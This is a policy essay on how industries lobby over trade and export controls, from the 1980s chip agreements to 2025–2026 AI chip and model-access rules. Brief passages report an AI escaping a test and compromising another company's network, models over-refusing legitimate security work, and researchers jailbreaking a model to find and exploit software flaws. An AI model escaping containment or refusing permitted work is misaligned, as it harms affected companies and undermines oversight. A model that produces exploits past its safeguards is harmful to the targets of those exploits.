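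The price floors were only part of the cause. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to surging demand and the production cuts. EPROM prices did not jump even though they also had floors, because American firms still made EPROMs and Japanese firms had much less control over the supply.

Chip users suffered from shortages as well as higher prices. Compaq's chief executive, Rod Canion, told senators that "we could not get parts to build the computers" that customers wanted (Senate Finance Committee, *Renewal of the United States-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, 1991). Irwin cites a rough estimate that American chip producers gained $260 million, foreign producers gained $835 million and buyers lost $1.2 billion.

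### Why the computer makers were late

Computer makers had a growing reason to care about chip prices, because chips rose from 6.4% of the value of the computer industry's output in 1982 to 15% in 1986. But their main association, the American Electronics Association, also represented chip makers. The SIA consulted the association before filing the 1985 petition, and the association wrote to the government in support. Many of its members hoped the Japanese market would open to their own products in a similar way, and they could not imagine an outcome that would hurt them. They assumed the high dumping findings were a bargaining tool.

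Computer makers protested when prices jumped in September 1986, and their trade association warned that its members might have to move production abroad. The SIA responded by giving the Commerce Department better cost data. The next quarter's price floors were lower, and the protests achieved little. In July 1988, with prices rising again, the computer maker Tandem asked the trade association's board to seek major changes to the agreement, but the board essentially ignored the request. A second trade association was poorly suited to campaigning about trade with Japan because it had Japanese members.

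In early 1989 the chief executives of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem therefore set up the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP) and invited other computer makers to join for $50,000 each. Its first project was the semiconductor agreement. By 1991 the CSPP had eleven members, five of which (IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment, NCR and Unisys) also belonged to the SIA. These companies had tried to moderate the merchant chip makers from inside the SIA, and the CSPP gave them a second organisation in which the merchant chip makers had no vote.

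### The joint position of 1990

The 1986 agreement was due to expire in July 1991. American trade negotiators, who had previously taken advice on chips only from the SIA, now heard conflicting demands from two industries. They told the SIA and the CSPP to settle their differences themselves. The talks took at least eight months, and in October 1990 the two groups published a joint proposal.

| Issue | Chip makers' starting position | Computer makers' starting position | Joint proposal |
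| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price floors | Keep them | Abolish them | Abolish them; Japanese firms keep cost records, and officials investigate new dumping complaints quickly |
| 20% share of the Japanese market | Keep the target | Dislike targets, but have little at stake | Keep the target and extend the deadline to the end of 1992 |
| Sanctions on Japan | Use them if Japan falls short | Avoid any that hurt computer makers | Use them if necessary |

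The computer makers had to accept a numerical target, although Canion told the senators that they abhorred "managed trade". The chip makers gave up the price floors. Neither side lost much. Most American chip makers had left the DRAM business for good, and market prices had been well above estimates of the floors since 1989. The target applied to what Japanese companies bought, so it cost American computer makers nothing directly. Canion also saw some benefit in the target, because sales in Japan would help American suppliers survive and make computer makers less dependent on Japanese ones.

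Japan at first denied that a new agreement was necessary, but signed one in June 1991. The public text included the 20% target, with a qualification that it was not a guarantee, and the United States lifted its remaining sanctions. An American negotiator described most of the differences between the joint proposal and the final agreement as technical. Irwin concludes that the SIA in 1986, and the SIA and CSPP together in 1991, effectively had a veto over the American position.

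Foreign firms' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. It later passed 29%, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, which argued that government targets were no longer needed. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor Council promotes cooperation on trade* (1997), the American and Japanese chip industries agreed in August 1996 to set up a joint council, which European and Korean producers later joined.

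### A duty on laptop screens

In July 1990, while the chip and computer industries were working out their compromise, seven small American makers of flat-panel displays filed a dumping complaint over Japanese imports. The most important product was the active-matrix liquid crystal display, a sharper screen that computer makers wanted for their next laptops. Tech Monitor reported that IBM, Apple and Compaq opposed a duty, saying no American company could meet their requirements.

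Their objection carried little legal weight. Under antidumping law, the Commerce Department decides whether foreign firms sold below fair value, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports injured American producers. Neither test includes the cost to American buyers. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Certain High-Information Content Flat Panel Displays and Display Glass Therefor from Japan* (1991) records that the Commission found injury in August 1991, with one of its four members dissenting. The duty was 62.7% on active-matrix screens and 7% on electroluminescent ones.

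The duty applied to screens but not to finished computers. A company that imported a $1,000 active-matrix screen to build a laptop in Texas owed $627, while one that built the same laptop in Ireland and shipped it to Texas owed nothing on the screen. The SIA had warned about this problem when defending its own agreement. Apple and other customers of the Japanese screen maker Hosiden soon arranged to build their laptops in Europe and Asia. Hosiden stopped exporting screens to the United States, according to Tech Monitor, but expected its total exports to grow from $29 million in 1990 to $44 million in 1991 because it could supply the same customers at their foreign plants.

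A week after the preliminary dumping ruling, however, Sharp announced a $30 million investment in American screen assembly, with 250 jobs in Washington state. Sharp denied any connection to the ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp to Make Laptop Screens in U.S* (1991). Tech Monitor pointed out that IBM could have pressed for an American factory too, since it made screens in Japan in a joint venture with Toshiba. That venture also gave IBM a reason to oppose the duty as a producer, so its opposition is weaker evidence of how users behave than Apple's or Compaq's.

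The computer makers also went to court. Apple, IBM, Compaq and Tandy are listed as plaintiffs alongside Hosiden, Hitachi and Matsushita in *Hosiden Corporation v. Advanced Display Manufacturers of America* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, 1996). A lower court had ordered the Commission to reconsider, but the Commission upheld its finding on active-matrix screens, Tech Monitor reported. The government still ended the duty on those screens in June 1993. At the same time, it was increasing its financial support for American screen makers, one of which wanted $180 million from the Pentagon towards a $400 million factory, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

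Tech Monitor doubted that IBM and Apple would bring the laptop work back, and the duty did not create a large domestic industry. An analyst quoted in Washington Technology's *U.S. Cedes Flat Panel Display Market to Asia* (1996) estimated that an American company would need $1 billion and at least three years to enter the market.

### Lessons to test on AI controls

The chip dispute suggests that users organise late. Computer makers complained within weeks of the first price rise, but they built an effective lobby only in 1989, after a second, longer rise. They responded much faster to the duty on screens. By then they had worked together for two years, and the biggest buyers objected before the duty became permanent. AI business users will therefore probably be mostly absent while officials draft the first controls, start lobbying after a control has raised prices or cut off a product, and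 respond faster the next time. This prediction would be weaker if users strongly opposed a first control before it had harmed them. Thousands of startups may well take longer to organise than the eleven large computer makers, which took nearly three years.

The screen dispute suggests that users who can relocate have more leverage. Moving abroad spared them the duty and undermined the government's case, because a measure meant to protect American manufacturing was sending it overseas. Governments are therefore likely to give way sooner to firms that can move the affected work than to firms that cannot. The lawsuit and the new subsidies may also have made the duty easier to drop, so the evidence is only suggestive.

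Rules also seem to last longer once users of the regulated product have helped to write them. The price floors, which chip makers had negotiated without the computer makers, lasted five years, and the screen duty lasted less than two. The market-share target, which both industries endorsed in 1990, was renewed for another five years. But the target had never cost American computer makers much, so they had little reason to attack it. The 7% duty on electroluminescent screens supports this simpler explanation, because the U.S. International Trade Commission (2000) voted to keep it even though no comparable deal backed it. Separating the two explanations would require a rule that users helped to design but that is expensive for them.

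The comparison with AI has limits. The price floors and the screen duty were import measures, so they are a better guide to a ban on Chinese models than to a limit on chip exports. American producers also started both disputes, whereas the economist Chad Bown describes the American chip industry as "a reluctant participant" in the recent trade conflict with China.

A larger difference is that neither measure aimed at safety. Chip makers appealed to national security, but the Defense Department stayed neutral, partly because some officials there wanted cheap Japanese components. The negotiators could leave the 1990 compromise to the two industries because they were mainly disputing which of them would pay. Much of the harm that a safety duty on AI developers is meant to prevent would fall on people who neither make nor buy the models. Developers and business users could agree on a rule that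 suits them both and lasts for years but does little to protect anyone else.

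## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and the 2026 limits on model access

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which limited American chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, but a year later it blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. If multinational exposure drives lobbying, the firms with the most business in the affected countries should have lobbied hardest against these measures.

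### How the diffusion rule worked

Earlier American controls on AI chips mostly applied to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere, but relaxed the requirement for some buyers. The bureau said it feared that advanced models would help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks.

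The 2025 AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups, usually called tiers (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). A buyer's access to chips depended on where its data centre and headquarters were.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Trusted status for companies based there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No limit | Could build data centres in most of the world |
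| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland | A cap for each country | Could build larger data centres in approved places |
| Bottom | 23 countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, plus Macau | Near-certain refusal | None |

A Chinese company that wanted chips for a data centre in Japan would also almost certainly have been refused, because the rule applied according to the parent company's nationality.

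Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cap at 49,901 H100s through 2027, which would cost roughly $1.25 billion. A government could get up to double that amount by making security commitments to the United States. Orders of up to 1,699 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Because the cap measured computing power, it covered fewer chips as they improved, such as only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

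Cloud companies could avoid the national caps by applying for trusted data-centre status. A company from the United States or an allied country needed to apply only once, and could then build in any country outside the bottom tier. In return, it had to meet 19 requirements, including vetting its staff and reporting what it installed. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, at least three quarters in the United States and allied countries combined, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

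These percentages favoured large companies. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, while one with 200,000 could have put only 14,000 there.

Middle-tier companies could apply for a separate status, whose limits rose from about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027. Four government departments had to approve each application, and the applicant had to show that it was removing Chinese suppliers from its supply chain.

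The rule also covered model weights, or trained parameters. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model if training had taken 10^26 or more computing operations, about ten times as many as for models of GPT-4's generation. Companies from the United States and allied countries could still receive such weights in most places if they met security conditions. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also effectively exempted foreign customers who only sent questions to a model in an American data centre, since they never received its weights.

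### Who asked for what

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before it came out, and that Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than at home. China provided 17% of Nvidia's revenue, but earlier controls already kept the best chips out of China. The new rule threatened business elsewhere, such as a $4.3 billion partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL to build supercomputers and cloud services.

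Nvidia opposed the rule outright. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret and asked for a return to the policies of the first Trump administration. He said much more about America losing its lead than about lost orders, which fits the prediction that a chip seller will argue mostly about the future during a shortage.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which had negotiated for the chip makers in the 1980s, also objected, writing to President Biden with SEMI, which represents the makers of chipmaking tools (Virtualization Review, 2025). Toolmakers do not export AI chips, but they sell more machines when chip makers have more customers. The SIA's president, John Neuffer, said the rule would hurt American chip makers. The export limit presumably caused less trouble inside the association than the import limits proposed in 1985,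 because it threatened sellers' revenue without raising American buyers' prices.

Oracle ran the most detailed public campaign against the rule. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, wrote a series of blog posts. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) worked from a leaked draft and complained that BIS was about to regulate nearly all commercial cloud computing without consulting the industry. A month later, in *America Last*, Glueck (2025) asked the new administration to withdraw the final rule, take 90 days and start again with a proposal that companies could comment on. Glueck accepted controls on China, and even said that American industry did not oppose stricter ones, but objected to limits on other countries.

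Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably break the 7% limit. Neither post mentions Malaysia. Glueck instead calculated that a company could put only 25% of its computing power in the middle tier, so at 7% per country it could serve just three and a half of some 143 countries. That is true only if the company uses its full allowance in each country. It could also have put 1% in each of 25 countries, although small data centres may not be worth building. Glueck had a better point about growth at home. Because the limits were percentages, a company that installed more chips in America for video games could then have sent more to Malaysia, even though the risk from a given number of chips there would have been the same.

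Glueck also spoke for AI-consuming firms, saying that chips used by a bank to catch money launderers or by a national health system threatened nobody. Those users said much less themselves. The Federal Register (2025) lists only 67 public comments on a rule that affected almost every country. That count doesn't show who commented, but it doesn't suggest a mass campaign by business users.

In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to the placing of allies in the middle tier and to the limits on American data centres there. According to GeekWire, the countries he named included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, where Microsoft and its rivals have major operations. Microsoft asked for changes to the rule, while Oracle wanted it withdrawn. Part of the difference may be that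 a company with more total computing power could build more under a 7% limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis put "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in the title of its analysis, although Microsoft had also lobbied against the rule.

If exemptions work as the studies of rules of origin suggest, trusted status should have made the American cloud companies less hostile to the rule. CSIS expected owners of new data centres in Malaysia to lease them to American cloud companies, which could move in at once, because local operators would be waiting for approval while their loans came due. Glueck acknowledged that officials were presenting the rule as protection for American cloud companies, but said the companies did not need it. He probably rejected this protection because the exemption also limited how much its holders could grow abroad, and an advantage over Malaysian competitors was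 little use to Oracle if it could not build what it had planned in Malaysia.

Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and make it stricter. It does not sell chips or run a worldwide cloud business, so it had far less to lose from the caps. *Securing America's compute advantage* (Anthropic, 2025), published two weeks before companies had to comply, recommended stronger export controls on chips. In its formal comment to the Commerce Department, Anthropic said any changes should make the rule better at keeping advanced chips from China, and proposed a crackdown on smuggling. *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls* (McKay) also quotes the company as saying that the rule would help ensure that "the coming AI infrastructure buildout happens in America by American firms."

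A developer that depends on American computing power gains from such a buildout, and Anthropic's leaders also believe that advanced AI in China would be dangerous, so either motive could explain the company's support. The control on weights applied to developers of closed models like Anthropic's, but it would have burdened them little as long as customers used the models over the internet and American clouds hosted them.

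### What replaced the diffusion rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which CSIS had predicted the Trump administration would probably keep and expand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Smith had made much the same complaint in February. The bureau's head told staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

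Lobbying probably helped bring about the repeal, but it is hard to say how much, because the new administration rejected much of its predecessor's AI policy and the countries in the middle tier had complained too. CSIS's wrong prediction does show that an informed observer did not consider the repeal inevitable.

BIS at first replaced the rule with guidance. It warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, and about the possible consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models. It also advised exporters on how to spot diversion, in which a buyer secretly passes chips to someone else. The administration had kept up the pressure on China, which Oracle said the industry accepted, but dropped the caps on other countries, which the industry had fought.

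The older rules remained in force, but some companies were unsure which ones. In May 2026, BIS clarified that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The remote-access rule of November 2026 then restored licence requirements for chips bound for several of the countries that CSIS had expected the diffusion rule to hurt most, including Malaysia and Brazil. The new rule exempted qualifying American buyers.

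### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyberdefence work.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all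 its customers to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, so the shutdown affected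 its business too.

Commerce eased the order in stages. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

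OpenAI also limited access to a new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, though no order required it to. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward a wider release.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Under the second power, Anthropic needed a licence even to let a Canadian accountant use Fable 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that Commerce often sends is-informed letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment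 to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad.

The legal dispute is mainly about what counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable's users never receive the technology, because they send a question and get an answer without seeing the weights or source code. BIS said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access.

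Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign company could distil a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The company would then acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights. The essay compares this to ordinary software, whose source code programmers can sometimes work out from the version that customers run. The export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. That seems a strong answer for ordinary users, who are not trying to copy anything, but it is weaker for a company that distils models on an industrial scale. The order did not distinguish between the two.

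The 2025 diffusion rule would have given BIS a specific category for controlling the weights of closed models, but the administration dropped it a year before the 2026 limits on model access. Even if it had stayed in place, the rule would not have covered customers who only sent questions to a model.

### How developers and customers responded

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It warned that if the government recalled models whenever someone found a narrow way around their safeguards, no frontier developer could release anything new. Opposing limits on its foreign customers served its commercial interest, as had asking for tighter limits on chip exports in 2025.

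Profit less fully explains Anthropic's other demand, that the government be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process. Anthropic said it had already taken this position in public. Such a law could block Anthropic's own products as well as its competitors'. Anthropic also asked for the rules to apply equally to all frontier developers, which has commercial value after an order that hit one company.

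To get its models back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so American software companies remained slightly worse off after the order ended. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and some of its computing power for testing. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is, based partly on what an attacker gains and how easily others could find the technique.

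The evidence on business customers is thin. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. Its Canadian staff gave it a clear reason to object, but one lawsuit is weak evidence about thousands of other customers. The June limit also affected Americans' access, which gave purely domestic firms a reason to object as well. Business users had been expected to stay out of disputes over foreign access because limits on foreigners were assumed not to affect Americans. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) suggests that the Fable 5 order also helps explain the July letter in favour of open-weight models.

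### The senators' letter

On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to Lutnick and other senior officials (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the government may need to act quickly against dangerous models. In a recent example, OpenAI models had broken out of a test in July and compromised another company's network. But the senators objected to secret standards and unpredictable decisions. They asked for answers within 30 days to nine questions, including who decides, under what legal authority, and how a company can appeal. They also wanted Congress to write a permanent framework.

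The senators argued on commercial grounds that companies will hesitate to build an American model into important work if they might lose it overnight, and that cheap Chinese models are available as replacements. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. They also said that the victim of the OpenAI breach had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of the necessary requests.

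The share price reflects at most what investors expected, and other news may have moved it. The breach is better evidence, but it concerns models refusing requests rather than a government cutting off access. The two problems are connected if developers make their models more restrictive to avoid a government order, as Anthropic made its own more restrictive to end one.

How likely customers are to switch models depends on how much an interruption would harm them. Eighteen days is about 5% of a year, and Anthropic's customers could fall back on its older models, so a firm that uses AI to draft marketing copy had little reason to accept a worse model permanently. A hospital or power company that cannot tolerate any interruption has a much stronger reason to switch. A model whose weights it has already downloaded would protect it, because access to that model could not be cut off by a letter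 to the developer. An American open-weight model would do this as well as a Chinese one, provided it was good enough for the job.

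## The GAIN AI Act: chip buyers against the chip seller

Microsoft and Amazon sided with Nvidia on chip exports in February 2025, when executives of both companies asked the Trump administration on the same day to reconsider the diffusion rule, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). By November both were reportedly backing the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which would have limited Nvidia's sales to China by requiring chip makers to offer advanced chips to American buyers first. Cloud companies and AI developers use chips as an input, so trade theory predicts that they would support such a limit. But the bill would also have made it easier for large American companies to send chips to their own data centres abroad, which could also explain their support.

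### How the bill worked

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, led the bill, which went through several versions. They introduced one of these, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), with four colleagues on 6 November. It required a licence to sell advanced data-centre chips to any company based in a "country of concern", or with a parent company there. About two dozen countries, including China, fell into this category.

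If Nvidia had wanted to sell 10,000 chips to a company in Shanghai, it would first have had to publish a notice and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them. If an American company asked for 4,000 and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days, it would have had priority for those 4,000. To export the other 6,000, Nvidia would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing one within 12 months, and that it was not giving foreign buyers better terms. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse a licence without this certification, and certifying would not have guaranteed one.

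The backlog test counted unfilled orders for the chip being sold and for comparable chips that shared its production process or supplies, so a queue for Nvidia's newest chips might have blocked exports of an older one. Officials judging what Nvidia could foresee would also have considered what it had told investors.

The bill covered data-centre chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, a little under a third of an H100's. It also covered weaker chips that had high performance for their size or moved data very quickly. These included the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia had reduced its processing performance to comply with earlier American controls but had kept its memory fast.

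The November bill had an exemption that was missing from the amendment Banks and Warren filed on 2 September (Congressional Record, 2025). It would have let Commerce designate a company as a "trusted United States person". The company could then have sent chips to its own data centres in any country not of concern without the usual licences, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. It would have had to pass annual audits, keep at least half its computing power in the United States, and have no more than 10% of its ownership in countries of concern.

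The diffusion rule would have let a trusted company put at most 7% of its chips in any one middle-tier country. The GAIN AI Act had no limit for each country, so the company could have put 20% of its chips in the United Arab Emirates.

Other changes between September and November addressed chip makers' complaints. On 5 September the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told congressional leaders that no company could make the certification, because any American could block an export indefinitely just by expressing interest. It also warned that normal production times might count as a backlog, that companies would have to publish confidential information, and that the bill would reach gaming chips and more than 140 additional countries. The November bill counted only documented orders that the seller could not fill within standard lead times. It covered only data-centre chips, required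 licences only for the countries of concern, and did not make sellers publish prices or customers' names. Nvidia still opposed the bill, so the company's main objection was presumably to the limit itself.

### Who took which side

Most of the evidence about the buyers' positions comes from one Wall Street Journal report of 13 November, which relied on unnamed sources. Reuters summarized it in *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (Business Recorder, 2025), but could not immediately verify it, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a later Bloomberg article carried by Transport Topics, also describes Microsoft and Amazon as supporters of the act.

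| Company | Position | Evidence | Main interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | For | Public support, according to the Journal | Buys Nvidia's chips and runs data centres abroad |
| Amazon's cloud unit | For | Officials told Senate staff privately, according to the Journal | The same, though Amazon also designs chips |
| Anthropic | For | The Journal's report; its lobbying disclosure lists the bill | Needs computing power and fears advanced Chinese AI |
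| Nvidia | Against | Its own public statements | Wants to sell to China |
| Meta | None | The Journal's report | Buys Nvidia's chips for its own use |
| Google | None | The Journal's report | Designs its own chips but also offers Nvidia's to cloud customers |

Anthropic listed the bill in its lobbying disclosure for the third quarter of 2025, the first quarter in which it spent $1 million on lobbying, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The disclosure on its own does not show whether the company supported or opposed the bill.

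Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Legis1, a lobbying tracker, reports $1.9 million for the third quarter, when the GAIN AI Act was added to the Senate's defence bill. Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site, reports $1.46 million for the fourth, which leaves about $1.6 million for the first half of the year.

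Nvidia also hired outside lobbyists. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 of income from Nvidia for the fourth quarter and listed two former aides to Senator Roger Wicker among the lobbyists on the account. Wicker chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and his package of amendments to the defence bill had included the GAIN AI Act. BGR described its work only as semiconductor trade and AI, and there is no evidence that its lobbyists changed Wicker's mind.

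### Whether American buyers were short of chips

Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, so the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* also quotes Nvidia calling the diffusion rule "doomer science fiction" and saying that nobody should revive it.

Two of the bill's supporters, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the think tank American Compass, answered in a joint letter to the Senate. They quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had told investors in August, "Everything's sold out" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). They added that at the end of 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's newest chips about a year ahead.

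Nvidia's denial could still be accurate in a narrow sense. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Chinese companies could get only the weakened H20, while American customers could order much better chips, so the two groups were not competing for the same product. Supporters of the act argued in their letter that the H20 competes with those better chips for memory and packaging. That seems the stronger argument, because an American customer who wants an H200 loses out if the memory for it goes into an H20. The argument does not show how many more chips American companies would have gotten, and the number was probably small then because H20 sales to China were still tiny that autumn.

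The bill's critics said some buyers were short of something other than chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said on 29 October that the company had been short of data-centre space or power, not chips. A day later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said power might be the bottleneck and chips might become one later. Amazon and Microsoft both donate to Brookings, but the article opposed a bill they supported.

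Brookings also argued that a right of first refusal would lower the price of American chips. A Chinese buyer would have less reason to negotiate seriously if an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute, and foreign chip makers would know when their competitors had a sale pending. The November bill reduced this problem by keeping prices and customers' names confidential. Lower chip prices would also help Microsoft and Amazon, so this objection is mostly another form of the conflict between seller and buyer.

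CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill was protectionist because it would have rationed older chips that the government otherwise allowed China to buy, to favour American customers rather than for security. It also cited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had said in July that there were enough chips for the next couple of years.

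Supporters replied that if Nvidia was right that chips were plentiful, it could meet American demand, make the certification and export the rest. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill would end sales to China, but it doesn't address the delays the bill would cause. Even if no American buyer wanted the chips, a sale would have waited three weeks for the notice period to end, and then for a licence. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said such delays were "a gift for Huawei", China's leading AI chip maker.

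### Why the buyers supported it

Anthropic had the clearest interest in chip supply, because it needs huge amounts of computing power and would gain if its cloud providers received more chips. Hood's and Jassy's remarks suggest that supply was less urgent for Microsoft and Amazon, because more chips are little use to a company without the electricity to run them. The two companies may have wanted protection against a later shortage, or fewer chips for Chinese cloud companies that compete with them abroad.

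The licence exemption fits Microsoft's record better. In July 2025 its president, Brad Smith, warned against new export controls that could stop American companies from leading the world in exporting AI services. He hoped for more agreements like the one that let the United Arab Emirates buy American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). The GAIN AI Act would have restricted Nvidia's Chinese customers while making Microsoft's foreign data centres easier to supply. The companies backing the bill favoured the exemption, according to investingLive (2025), which relayed the Journal's report. Their position resembles Xerox's support for strict rules of origin in photocopiers, which raised its competitors' costs more than its own.

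Supporters of the bill who were not chip buyers mainly cited national security in public. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and several other former officials signed a letter supporting it, according to MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*. Anthropic also made the security argument. Earlier in the year, it had called for tighter chip controls and described Chinese smugglers' methods, some of which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales", according to Fortune. But the bill was a weak security measure on its own, because it did not ban sales to China and would have let the Commerce Department license exports of any chips that Americans did not want. Someone mainly worried about Chinese AI would support it only if they expected the chip shortage to last or thought Congress would not pass anything stricter.

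Microsoft's and Amazon's support therefore only partly confirms the prediction that firms favor export limits on the inputs they use. A bill with the right of first refusal and no exemption would be a cleaner test. The September amendment was close to that, but the reports of the two companies' support come from November.

Google's silence fits the theory, because a company that trains models on its own chips gains less from a better supply of Nvidia's. Meta's silence is harder to explain, because it would have benefited from a better supply and spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in Issue One's analysis. It may have expected Microsoft and Amazon to lobby for the bill, since American buyers would all have had the same right of first refusal. It also rents out much less computing power abroad than they do, so the exemption was probably worth less to it.

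Smaller buyers appeared mainly in politicians' arguments. In *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren said that small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind China's technology giants for chips. No small business or startup that only uses AI is among the firms reported to have taken a side, which is expected because such firms buy little computing power directly.

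### How Nvidia won

The White House had already been moving towards allowing more chip sales to China. It barred H20 exports in April 2025, but in August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips there if the government received 15% of the revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC* reports that H20 sales came to only about $50 million in Nvidia's third quarter, which its finance chief called negligible.

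In September Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act (Akin, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025). The Senate passed it anyway on 9 October as part of its annual defence bill. The House defence bill did not include it, so the two chambers had to negotiate over whether to keep it. In November the White House reportedly asked members of Congress to oppose the act.

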